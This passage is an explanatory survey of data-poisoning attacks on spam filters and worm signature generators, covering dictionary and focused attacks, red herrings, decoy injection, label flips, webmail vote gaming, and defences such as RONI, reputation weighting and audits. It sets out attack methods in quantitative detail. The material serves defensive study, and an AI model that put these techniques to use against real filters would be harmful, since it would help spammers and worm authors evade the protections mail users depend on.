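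### Dictionary and focused attacks

Nelson and colleagues derive the attacker's best message from two properties of these formulas. Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The only drawback of adding words is therefore that the attack message gets longer. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word, while one who knows the exact text of a future message needs only the words in it.

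A dictionary attack approximates the first case. Nelson and colleagues built one from the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary and another from the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. They also simulated the optimal attack, which uses every possible word. They took their email from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 39,399 legitimate and 52,790 spam messages and draws on the email archive of the energy company Enron.

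With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages (about 1%) were enough to make SpamBayes useless to most users. At this level, the Usenet version of the attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. It did more damage than the Aspell version because the newsgroup posts also contain slang and common misspellings. The attack barely affected the classification of spam. Nelson and colleagues consider legitimate messages marked "unsure" nearly as harmful as false alarms, since users must either search a second folder or sort these messages themselves.

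The figure of 1% understates how much text the attacker sent. At 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, and the Aspell attack about 7 times as many. Half as many messages, or 1%, would still contain roughly three times as many tokens as all the other mail. A limit on message length would stop these messages, though an attacker could respond with shorter lists of well-chosen words. The experiments tested a word-counting filter from 2008, so their percentages do not describe current mail services.

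A focused attack targets one message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid could send the customer spam that names the competitor, its products and its staff. To test this, Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and started from a clean mailbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability.

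With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the verdict for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These rates are rough estimates because there were only twenty targets, but the direction of the effect agrees with the table above. The scores of words in the attack rose sharply while those of other words fell slightly, so an attacker who guesses only part of a message can still change its verdict.

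### When a user's correction completes the attack

If a filter retrains only on its own mistakes, an attacker must get a message past it to distort its training. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, found a way to do both with the same message. POPFile, another filter that learns from word counts, treated every repetition of a word as separate evidence, whereas SpamBayes counts only how many messages contain the word.

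Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a spam message that POPFile had caught and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In that user's mail the word was almost neutral, with a probability of 0.46 for spam and 0.54 for legitimate mail. Repeated 1,000 times, this small difference became overwhelming evidence that the message was legitimate, and POPFile let it through. When the user corrects the mistake, as the program encourages, the filter adds 1,000 occurrences of "one" to its spam counts.

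In a second demonstration, Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end". POPFile accepted all three, and a user then correctly relabelled them as spam. After that, POPFile misclassified a legitimate message containing these words, which it had previously accepted with near certainty. The three words were chosen to fit that message, so the test shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure the error rate for ordinary mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming propose capping how often a word counts within one message, extending the list of common words to ignore, or excluding words that are almost neutral. A cap would remove the effect of repetition, but an attacker could still spread a large vocabulary over several messages, as in a dictionary attack.

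### False features in worm samples

The spam attacks make the learned malicious class too broad, so it covers legitimate mail. An attacker can also make it too narrow. The main early examples involve computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. Polygraph, a research system from 2005, learned to recognise worms that change most of their bytes with every copy. It compared pools of suspicious and innocuous network flows (streams of data between machines) and extracted byte strings typical of the suspicious ones. This could work because some bytes must stay the same for the worm to exploit its target.

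Newsome, Karp and Song, who had designed Polygraph, attacked it the following year in *Paragraph* (2006). They gave it only genuine, correctly labelled worm samples, but added byte strings that the worm did not need. One type of Polygraph signature, the conjunction, consists of all strings that occur in every suspicious sample, and it flags only flows that contain all of them. Any unnecessary string that occurs in every sample therefore becomes a requirement for flagging a flow.

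In the randomised "red herring" attack, each copy of the worm contains each of m false strings with probability q. After n samples, about m·qⁿ of these strings have occurred every time and are part of the signature. A new copy contains all of them with probability q raised to that power, so the expected miss rate is

1 − q^(m·qⁿ)

Newsome and colleagues placed 400 two-byte strings in padding that their test exploit already needed. If each string appears in a sample with probability q = 0.995, about 242 false strings remain in the signature after 100 samples, and the expected miss rate is 70%. After 500 samples, it is still about 15%. Tests with generated worm samples confirmed the formula behind these figures.

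In another version, every copy of the worm starts with all 400 strings. Once a signature requires all of them, the worm drops one and passes undetected until the learner sees a new sample and publishes an update. The worm then drops another, and so on for 400 rounds in total. Unlike the randomised version, this one needs a way to find out when a new signature is in use.

A simulation estimated how far a worm could spread during this delay, assuming a million vulnerable machines, a learner that watched 1,000 internet addresses, and instant updates after every sample. Between samples, the worm infects about one in a thousand of the remaining machines. If the learner needs five samples, the worm infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5%, before the correct signature stops it. If the learner needs 400, the worm infects 330,000, or 33%. Real updates take time to distribute, so the assumption of instant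 updates favours the defender.

Newsome and colleagues found that Hamsa, a newer signature generator, was less vulnerable. It stops adding strings as soon as a signature causes few enough false alarms. With the same 400 strings and q = 0.995, Hamsa missed 5% of worms after 100 samples.

### Evidence that the learner counts several times

Polygraph could also produce a Bayes signature, which adds up evidence from many strings without requiring all of them. Red herrings raise the scores of worm samples but have little effect on this signature, because Polygraph sets the threshold from the scores of innocuous flows, which do not change if the red herrings never occur in normal traffic.

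The attacker can get around this by choosing strings that do occur in normal traffic, but always together and only in one uncommon kind of request, and putting only some of them in each worm sample. Newsome and colleagues call this a correlated outlier attack. Suppose ten such strings occur together in 5% of innocuous flows, and each worm sample contains three of them at random. Each string then appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of innocuous flows, a likelihood ratio of 6. The learner treats the strings as independent and multiplies their ratios, so an innocuous flow with all ten scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

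Suppose the bytes that the worm needs occur in one innocuous flow in 100,000. A worm sample then scores 6³ × 100,000, or about 22 million, which is less than the legitimate request scores. Any threshold low enough to catch even one worm sample therefore also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic. More samples do not help, because the frequencies stay the same. The result depends on the independence assumption, which makes the learner count one unusual kind of request as ten separate pieces of evidence.

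Newsome and colleagues analysed this attack mathematically but did not run it against a working system. They suggest it would also work on spam filters, for instance with words that usually occur together in job offers. A user who foresaw the problem might hesitate to label such a message as spam.

### Decoys among the suspicious samples

The attacks in *Paragraph* need no labelling errors. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) added decoys that are mislabelled as worms. Every time their simulated worm sends a copy of itself, it also sends a harmless flow to the same address. Many collection systems classify a flow by its source or destination, so they put the decoy into the suspicious pool along with the worm. A honeypot, a machine set up to attract attacks, treats all incoming traffic as suspicious, for example.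 It is accurate to label the decoy "suspicious" but not "worm", so noise injection lies between honest labelling and the false labels of a label-flip attack.

Each decoy shares random byte strings with the worm copy it accompanies, but lacks the bytes needed for the exploit. Polygraph groups similar flows to filter out noise, and it favours groups whose common strings are rare in normal traffic. The random strings are rarer than the exploit bytes, so Polygraph tends to group each worm copy with its own decoy. Each resulting signature matches one copy of the worm and misses the others.

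To mislead the Bayes signature as well, the attacker puts overlapping fragments of a string that is fairly common in legitimate traffic into the decoys. Perdisci and colleagues used "Firefox/0.10.1" and "shockwave-flash", each of which occurred in about 12% of web requests, and cut them into nine-character pieces. A legitimate request with the whole string matches all of its pieces, and each match raises the request's score, much as in the correlated outlier attack. With one decoy per worm, the signature flagged 11.7% of innocuous flows at the highest threshold that still caught every worm, and at any higher threshold it missed all the worms.

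Polygraph's designers reported that it tolerated at least 80% noise in the suspicious pool, but that figure applied to ordinary noise. One decoy per worm amounts to only 50% noise, yet Perdisci and colleagues conclude that it could prevent useful signatures in a majority of cases. Their results support this less well if the defender needs only one working signature. With one decoy per worm, all three types of signature failed together in 44% of 45 trials using one set of strings and in 20% of 20 trials using another. With two decoys per worm, the rates were 62% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues ran these trials on their own reconstruction of Polygraph because the original software was not public.

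Better labelling would remove the decoys, since a monitor on a test machine can check whether a flow takes control of the program it attacks. Red herrings would remain, because they occur in real worms. Newsome and colleagues therefore recommend also tracing which parts of a sample make the exploit work, so that the learner can ignore the rest. Spam filters have no equally clear test, since no particular word makes a message spam.

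Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) studied the general problem in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*. Their slides, *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, describe lower bounds on how quickly any pattern-extracting algorithm of this kind can reach a correct signature against an adversary. Such bounds imply that a better extraction algorithm alone cannot eliminate the delay.

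### Rejecting messages that harm the filter

Even when labels are correct, the operator can check how each message would affect the classifier. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that does this, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). To test a candidate message, RONI draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the existing mail, trains the filter with and without the candidate, and compares the errors on the validation set. It does this for five independent draws and rejects the candidate if the average increase in errors is large.

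In the experiment, RONI identified every dictionary attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages accepted by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The gap is clear but narrow, given that about 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate. The large effect of some ordinary spam suggests that a filter trained on only 20 messages is unstable.

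The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages, 15 for each of seven attack variants. None of the ordinary spam was wrongly rejected, but even if all 120 results are independent, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. A company that receives 5,000 spam messages a week could then lose as many as 125 useful training examples a week. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned larger test sets.

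An attacker might also try to stay below the rejection limit by dividing the dictionary among many messages, so that each affects fewer words in the validation mail. But if each message carries a tenth of the vocabulary, the attacker needs ten times as many messages to add the same count to every word. RONI could therefore force the attacker to send more messages even when it does not detect the attack, although the experiment did not test this.

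RONI could not tell focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets a message that has not yet arrived, so the damage may not show up in a validation set drawn from old mail. The operator could add examples of especially important messages to that set, such as earlier bids from regular suppliers. This would help only if the target resembles them, and the attacker may know more about the coming message than the operator does.

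### Resetting the thresholds

Another possible response is to accept the distorted scores and move the thresholds. Dictionary attacks tend to raise the scores of spam as well as those of legitimate mail, so legitimate messages might still score lower than spam. Nelson and colleagues tested this idea by splitting the training data in half, training SpamBayes on one half and scoring the other. For each possible threshold t they computed

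g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate messages above t)

The quantity g is the share of spam among all messages on the wrong side of the threshold t. It rises with t because more spam falls below t and fewer legitimate messages remain above it. The lower threshold was the value of t at which g reached 5% or 10%, and the upper threshold was the value at which it reached 95% or 90%.

With the new thresholds, SpamBayes marked no legitimate mail as spam at any tested strength of the dictionary attack, and only a moderate amount as unsure. However, it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data. Users would find more legitimate mail in the inbox, and fewer misfiled messages could enter later training with the wrong label, but the filter would no longer separate most spam.

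Moving the threshold can undo a shift in the class prior, but a change in the class distribution can also alter how messages rank by suspicion. In the worked example, the ten-word message rises from 0.0002 to 0.996, while a legitimate message containing only very common words stays close to zero because these words still score 0.16. If genuine spam with few informative words scores 0.95, no single threshold can block it and still deliver the ten-word message. A focused attack makes this problem worse because it raises the target's score and leaves the scores of most other messages almost unchanged.

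## How false labels distort both classes

Dictionary attacks and red herrings work with correct labels, so they don't change the legitimate class. Label flips can distort the prior and both classes at once. On a public webmail service, an attacker can flip labels by reporting spam as "not spam".

### The arithmetic of label flips

Let a share p of all items be malicious. An attacker relabels a share r of the malicious items as legitimate and a share s of the legitimate items as malicious, picking them at random within each class. The learner then observes the class prior

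p̃ = (1 − r)p + s(1 − p)

and both class distributions become mixtures of the true ones:

p̃(x|M) = [(1 − r)p · p(x|M) + s(1 − p) · p(x|L)] / p̃

p̃(x|L) = [rp · p(x|M) + (1 − s)(1 − p) · p(x|L)] / (1 − p̃)

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages are spam and the attacker relabels half of the spam as legitimate, so that p = 0.1, r = 0.5 and s = 0. The observed prior halves to 0.05. The class labelled legitimate now holds 9,500 messages, of which 500, or about 5.3%, are spam. The malicious class is smaller but still contains only spam. If a word occurs in 30% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, its apparent frequency in legitimate mail rises to 1.7%, and its likelihood ratio falls from 300 to 18.

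When malicious items are rare, mislabeling a small share of legitimate items heavily contaminates the malicious class. With r = 0 and s = 0.05, 450 legitimate messages join the 1,000 spam messages and make up 31% of the messages labeled malicious. If an attacker combines r = 0.45 with s = 0.05, 450 messages move each way. The observed prior stays at 10%, so an operator who watches only the share of spam sees no change, even though 45% of the messages labeled malicious are legitimate.

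The effect on decisions follows from the probability that a message with features x carries a malicious label:

p̃(M|x) = (1 − r) p(M|x) + s(1 − p(M|x)) = s + (1 − r − s) p(M|x)

With s = 0, this probability can't exceed 1 − r. The company in the running example blocks a message only when its spam probability reaches 90%. If an attacker relabels 500 of the 5,000 weekly spam messages, r is 10%, and only a message that is certain to be spam still reaches the threshold. A filter that reproduced the label frequencies exactly would block almost nothing, but many filters don't reproduce them exactly. Naive Bayes, for example, tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 because of its independence assumption, and this would soften the effect.

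If false alarms and misses are weighted equally, it takes more flips to make the filter fail. In the earlier illustration with normally distributed scores and 10% spam, the filter misses 22% of spam when all labels are correct. If it learns the observed frequencies exactly, it misses 28% at r = 20%, 41% at r = 40% and all spam at r = 50%.

If r + s is below 1, random flips do not change the order of messages from least to most suspicious. An operator who knew r and s could therefore undo the damage by moving the threshold from t to s + (1 − r − s)t. In the company's case, the threshold would move from 90% to 81%.

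### Random and chosen flips

An attacker has no reason to flip labels at random. If the chance of a flip depends on the message, r becomes a function r(x), and the order of messages can change too. If a spammer's campaign makes up 2% of all spam and every message in it is relabelled as legitimate, the observed prior at p = 0.1 falls only from 10% to 9.8%. But for messages that resemble only this campaign, r(x) is 1 and the observed probability of spam is zero, so any threshold low enough to catch them would also block everything else.

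Much of the early research on this difference used support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov made a preliminary study of how well SVMs withstand manipulated labels, and proposed a correction. SVM training uses a matrix with an entry for each pair of examples, and each entry contains the product of their labels, written as +1 or −1. If every label flips independently with probability μ, the expected product of two different examples' labels shrinks by the factor (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 at μ = 0.1. The correction trains the SVM on these expected values. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) argues that flips in practice may not be independent or equally likely.

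*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) directly compares random flips with chosen ones. Finding the most harmful set of flips exactly is impractical, because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues stopped an exhaustive search that was still running after a month. Their method, ALFA, selects false labels that a classifier trained on clean data would fit poorly but one trained on the altered data would fit well. It alternates between refitting the classifier and choosing the flips again, and takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

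Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler rules for flipping labels on ten public data sets. The first rule flipped labels at random. The second started with the items nearest the boundary, as a careless labeller might, and the third with the items furthest from it, which are the easiest to classify. Each training set held 200 examples, half from each class, and each test set held 800. The table gives the share of training labels that each rule had to flip before the SVM did no better than chance, averaged here over the ten data sets. A linear SVM draws a straight boundary, while an RBF kernel allows a curved one.

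| Labels flipped first | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Hardest items | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Easiest items | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| ALFA's choice | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Honest mistakes on borderline messages thus do little harm, while false labels on blatant spam do a lot. Against a linear SVM, flipping the labels of the easiest items first worked as well as ALFA. An SVM with the 2011 correction resisted random flips, but Xiao and colleagues report that ALFA still greatly reduced its performance.

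These percentages probably overstate the danger to a large filter. With the RBF kernel, the average share of labels that ALFA needed to flip rose from 8.0% with 100 training examples to 12.6% with 300, and a mail provider trains on far more. Some classifiers were also weak before any attack. On one data set ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of 200 labels, but the RBF classifier's error rate there was already at least 35%. However, ALFA only approximates the worst case. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, formulated the optimal attack but also had to solve it with heuristics, so more damaging flips may exist.

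More recent work extends the comparison to learners that update step by step. Logistic regression, for example, takes small steps along a gradient. Each example contributes its features to the gradient, multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Relabelling a spam message as legitimate adds that message's features, divided by the number of examples in the batch, to the gradient. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) calculate how far each possible flip would turn the step away from the direction it would take without the attack, and flip the labels with the largest effect. They prove that, for a single step and plain averaging, no other set of flips within the same budget obstructs the step more.

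On two standard image collections, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, for both logistic regression and a small neural network. With the total number of flips held constant, the number of labels the attacker could choose from mattered more than the share of them it could flip. The simulated attacker is very well informed. It sees the model's parameters throughout training and chooses new flips in every round, which a spammer who votes once on each message cannot do.

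An attacker who targets a rare class may need to flip only a few labels. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, which changed 0.5% of all training labels but roughly a sixth of the truck labels, made the classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most about three points. Accuracy may not have dropped measurably because results vary between training runs, or because the clean model already misclassified many trucks.

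The damage also depends on the type of classifier. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. With 5% flipped, a linear SVM lost 2.75 percentage points of accuracy on the digits. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points on either collection, even at 20%. The attack did not target particular items, so the result does not show that random forests would resist targeted flips.

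### False votes in webmail

Labels in webmail are unusually easy for attackers to flip, because few honest users correct the filter's false alarms. In *Trusting Spam Reporters*, Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009) analysed a sample of reports from a large email provider, which contained about 1.5 million "this is spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "this is not spam" reports. If an attacker added 30,000 false "spam" reports a day, they would make up 2% of all "spam" reports. The same number of false "not spam" reports would make up half of all "not spam" reports.

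*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack it calls vote gaming. Spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised webmail accounts and had them vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These false labels let the spammers' internet addresses keep sending for longer. In four months of voting data from a large provider, the paper's detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. That count does not show how much extra spam reached users because of the false votes.

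In June 2010, Microsoft filed a lawsuit alleging a similar scheme with paid human voters. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), a statement from Microsoft's general manager of safety services, says that Boris Mizhen and others opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. Microsoft claimed that this tricked Hotmail into accepting the defendants' mail, and sued under the CAN-SPAM Act, the US federal law on commercial email. The case was filed in the US District Court in Seattle, and the defendants included two other individuals and several companies (Dark Reading, *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*).

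Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment, according to *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* (2010). One of his associates argued that the messages weren't spam, since many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported this defence and added that Mizhen was believed to have created those users' accounts for that purpose. If so, the false votes served both to train the filter and to defend the sender. Microsoft had also sued Mizhen in 2003, and he settled by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop sending spam to Hotmail users. The reports on the 2010 suit date from the weeks after its filing and give Microsoft's allegations, not a judgment or a settlement.

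Google has described attempts of the same kind against Gmail. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as not spam. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt changed Gmail's decisions.

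Attackers also use false reports to harm others, which raises s in the formulas. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponisation and lists competition, revenge and covering one's tracks as motives. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. A black-market advertisement discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. A classifier trained on app ratings would learn from the false ones too, although a rating is not in itself a training label.

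### Weighting reporters by reputation

A provider can give more weight to reports from users who have been right before. In the system that Zheleva and colleagues designed, each user has a trust score T between 0 and 1. The system groups nearly identical messages into campaigns, and adds up the trust scores of the trusted users who report a campaign as spam. If the sum passes a threshold, the system treats the whole campaign as spam. Some of its early reporters then gain trust, at most once per period, such as a day:

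T ← T + α(1 − T)

A user who reports "not spam" on a campaign that the system has already identified as spam loses trust each time:

T ← T − βT

With a low α and a high β, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. A new user who starts at zero and gains trust every day has a score of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ after n days. With α = 0.1 and a minimum score of 0.9 for trusted users, an attacker's account needs at least 22 days of correct reports. If β is 0.9, one penalised report reduces its score from 0.9 to 0.09, and the account needs another 21 days to recover.

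To test these settings, Zheleva and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users made half of the daily reports and lied in 70% of them. Under strict settings (α = 0.1, β = 0.9), almost no malicious users became trusted, but neither did 22% of the honest users. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, every honest user became trusted, and 14% of the trusted group was malicious. Malicious users who nearly always reported correctly became trusted even under the strict settings. They conclude that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless malicious users control most of the provider's accounts.

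This conclusion concerns the malicious share of the trusted group, and an attacker may need only a very small share to affect a single campaign. In the experiments on real reports, the threshold was usually 0.2% of the number of trusted users, and the minimum trust score was 0.3. For the largest group, 34,803 users, these values imply that about 233 accounts with the minimum score could get a newsletter classified as spam. Honest users could not outvote them, since the system adds up only the reports that call a message spam. A higher threshold would make this harder but would also catch less spam. When one trusted report was enough, the 34,803 users identified 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter, and this share fell sharply when the system required more reports.

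Reputation therefore depends on attackers being unable to keep many accounts well behaved for weeks. A spammer can build trust with little effort by sending spam to accounts they control and being the first to report it. Zheleva and colleagues suggest rewarding a random subset of early reporters to make this harder. An attacker who takes over a real user's account also gains its record of honest reports.

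### Limiting each source's influence

A simpler rule is to limit how many training examples one user or internet address can supply, or to give each user's reports less weight as they submit more. Bursztein recommends both, so that a small group cannot supply a large part of the training data. This assumes that accounts and addresses are scarce. Suppose a provider receives 30,000 honest "not spam" reports a day and counts at most one from each account. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can supply only 3% of these reports, however often each account votes. With 1.1 million accounts, the number that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged, the share would be 97%. The two numbers come from different data sets and years, so the calculation shows only why a cap per account fails against an attacker with very many accounts. Bursztein also notes that rate limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts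 and use compromised computers, and have contributed to a black market in both.

To limit the influence of any one source, some systems combine gradients by taking the median of each coordinate, or by discarding the largest and smallest values before averaging. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that their chosen label flips still reduced accuracy under both rules. They explain that each false label belongs to a genuine example, so the resulting gradient may not be extreme. These rules reliably remove only sources whose contributions differ clearly from the rest.

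### Detecting coordinated voters

False votes help a spammer only if many of them favour the same campaigns or senders, so a provider can look for accounts that vote alike. Ramachandran and colleagues cluster accounts to find such groups. They report that their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which look for bots that send spam, and had a false-positive rate of 0.17%. If this is the share of honest accounts that the method wrongly flags, a provider with 100 million honest voters would flag 170,000 of them. Ignoring their votes would do little harm, but closing their accounts would be a serious error.

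Clustering assumes that one attacker's accounts behave more like each other than like honest accounts. An attacker can weaken the pattern by having each account vote rarely and mix in honest votes, but then needs more accounts for the same effect. Hired people, as in Microsoft's allegation, would be harder than bots to recognise by the timing of their clicks, though they would still have to vote for the same sender's mail. Honest users can also vote alike, for example when a filter wrongly blocks a popular newsletter and thousands of subscribers mark it as not spam on the same morning.

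### Auditing a random sample

The random sample that analysts label by hand to track the prior can also expose false labels. This check works regardless of how many accounts the attacker has or how they behave, as long as the analysts choose the sample themselves and recognise the attacker's spam. In the example with r = 0.5, a random sample of 400 supposedly legitimate messages would contain about 21 spam messages. The estimated contamination would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal the attack and, if the flips are random, to adjust the threshold.

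A sample of this size is much less useful against chosen flips. The campaign that makes up 2% of spam accounts for only 0.22% of the messages labeled legitimate. A sample of 400 has a 41% chance of missing it completely, and a single spam message in the sample could just as well be an honest labeling mistake.

Searching only one suspicious class or label would also miss some flips. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examined FLIP, an attack that changes only labels and teaches an image classifier to predict a chosen class whenever a certain visual trigger appears. In one attack meant to get trucks classified as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on truck images and 1,209 carried the label "deer", so an audit of trucks alone would have missed 203 false labels.

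Auditing the "not spam" votes is more efficient than auditing all mail. If half of the 30,000 daily votes are false, a random sample of 50 would contain about 25 false ones. To catch a small campaign, analysts can sample separately from each group of messages that has received an unusual number of "not spam" votes. The provider also has to record which account supplied each label, so that when an audit exposes an account, it can remove that account's other votes from the training data and retrain the filter.

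## How induced false alarms change the legitimate class

A false alarm normally causes one legitimate message to be lost or delayed. In an online learner it can also change the next training set, because the filter either trains on the message as spam or never trains on it as legitimate. An attacker who causes a few false alarms, for instance by padding spam with business vocabulary, may therefore cause more without further effort.

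Let a(x) be the probability that the filter accepts a legitimate message with features x. If the filter learns the legitimate class only from accepted messages, its estimate is

p̂(x|L) = a(x) p(x|L) / A

where A is the share of all legitimate messages that it accepts. Legitimate mail of a kind that the filter often flags becomes rare in this estimate, so the learned legitimate class narrows. If the filter also trains on flagged messages as spam, the missing part moves to the malicious class. The result is the same as a label flip with s(x) = 1 − a(x), except that the filter's own errors determine which labels flip. Operators who face too many alarms often push in the opposite direction. They loosen thresholds, add exceptions or switch the detector off, all of which widen what counts as legitimate.

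### A feedback loop with a tipping point

Suppose a word occurs in 100 of the company's 5,000 legitimate training messages and in 10 of its 5,000 spam messages. In this toy filter, a legitimate message containing the word goes to the spam folder if the word's raw SpamBayes score exceeds 0.5. The filter recognises genuine spam by other words.

An attacker now adds k spam messages that contain the word. Its score passes 0.5 when it becomes more frequent in spam than in legitimate mail:

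(10 + k) / (5,000 + k) > 100 / 5,000

This requires k > 91.8, so 92 messages are enough. After 101 messages the score is 0.52. If the filter then misfiles the next 100 legitimate messages containing the word and trains on them as spam, the word has occurred in 211 of 5,201 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.67 without any further messages from the attacker.

The table tracks the word over a longer period. Each week, the filter receives 5,000 new messages of each class, with the original word frequencies, and keeps all its old mail.

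| Attack messages and source of labels | After the attack | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 10 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101, all labels correct | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 101, filter's own verdicts | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 101, filter ignores flagged mail | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 101, users correct 60% of misfiled mail | 0.52 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 80, filter's own verdicts | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

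The attack's effect fades if the classifier is trained on correct labels. Below the tipping point, it fades even under self-training, because legitimate messages containing the word are still classified correctly. Above the tipping point, leaving flagged mail out of training is no safer than learning it as spam. The spam counts stop changing, but the word becomes rarer in the legitimate class every week because legitimate messages containing it are flagged and left out.

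Users can reverse the loop if they correct enough mistakes. In this example, they have to correct about 55% of the misfiled messages for the word to appear more often in the legitimate class than in the spam class of each week's mail.

Forgetting old mail makes the damage worse. A filter that trains only on the latest week drops every attack message after one week, but by then it has misfiled as spam every legitimate message with the word. The training data has no message with the word labeled legitimate, so the word's raw score is 1. An investigator searching the current training data would find none of the attacker's messages.

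The toy example is heavily simplified. SpamBayes ignores words that score so close to 0.5, so a single word at 0.52 would have no effect. Smoothing, familiar senders and other legitimate words can all keep a message out of the spam folder. People who get no answer may call, or write again in different words, and the attacker could keep sending. The figure of 92 therefore does not apply to any real filter, although any filter that uses its own classifications as labels could have a tipping point.

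### Feedback on accepted items only

It is hard to establish how many false alarms users correct. The webmail provider in the previous section received fifty "spam" reports for every "not spam" report, which suggests that users correct few of them. However, Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of over 1,000 visitors to the publication's website, in which 52% said they regularly checked their spam folder, 26% did so occasionally and 12% never did. Readers of a security publication are probably more careful than most people, and someone who finds a lost message may read it without correcting the filter. Even if users corrected 52% of the misfiled messages in the toy example, the word's score would stay at about 0.52.

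Learning theory has a model for the extreme case of no corrections. In the standard model of online learning, a learner accepts or rejects each item and is then given the correct label. In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied a variant in which the learner is given the label only if it accepts the item. Someone sorting apples by taste, for example, learns whether an apple was good only by biting into it. Similarly, a spam filter in this setting gets a message's correct label only if it delivers the message to the inbox.

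*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), a paper by D. Sculley, applies the model to users who never open the spam folder. It finds that one-sided feedback can cripple learners that update only after a mistake, such as the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. These users report only the spam that reaches their inbox, so every update makes such a filter stricter. Reports of false alarms would make it less strict, but the users never see the legitimate messages in the spam folder.

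The apple-tasting remedy is to accept some items that the learner would otherwise reject, purely to obtain their labels. Sculley found that the standard method may request more labels than necessary, and tested two alternatives. One uses an active-learning method designed to request fewer labels. The other, to Sculley's surprise, uses margin-based learners without modification. These learners also update after a correct decision if it was close, so a delivered legitimate message that nearly went to the spam folder makes the filter more lenient. Both alternatives could be significantly more effective than the standard method, even when one class was rare. Under margin-based learning, however, a legitimate message that scores far inside the spam region still produces no feedback, and a successful attack can put messages there.

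*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) proves that, even with this feedback missing, a learner that makes no random choices can keep its mistakes over T items to at most about √(L · T · log T), up to a constant factor. Here L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes the best such learner would make in the worst case with full feedback. For L = 10 and 10,000 messages, the expression comes to about 960. The bound assumes that some rule available to the learner classifies every item correctly, so it covers an attacker who chooses the messages but not one who falsifies the labels.

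### Detectors that learn only from accepted traffic

A detector that models only normal traffic has no spam class for false alarms to move into, but it can still lose part of the legitimate class if it removes flagged traffic before retraining. If it removes too little, attack traffic can gradually contaminate the model.

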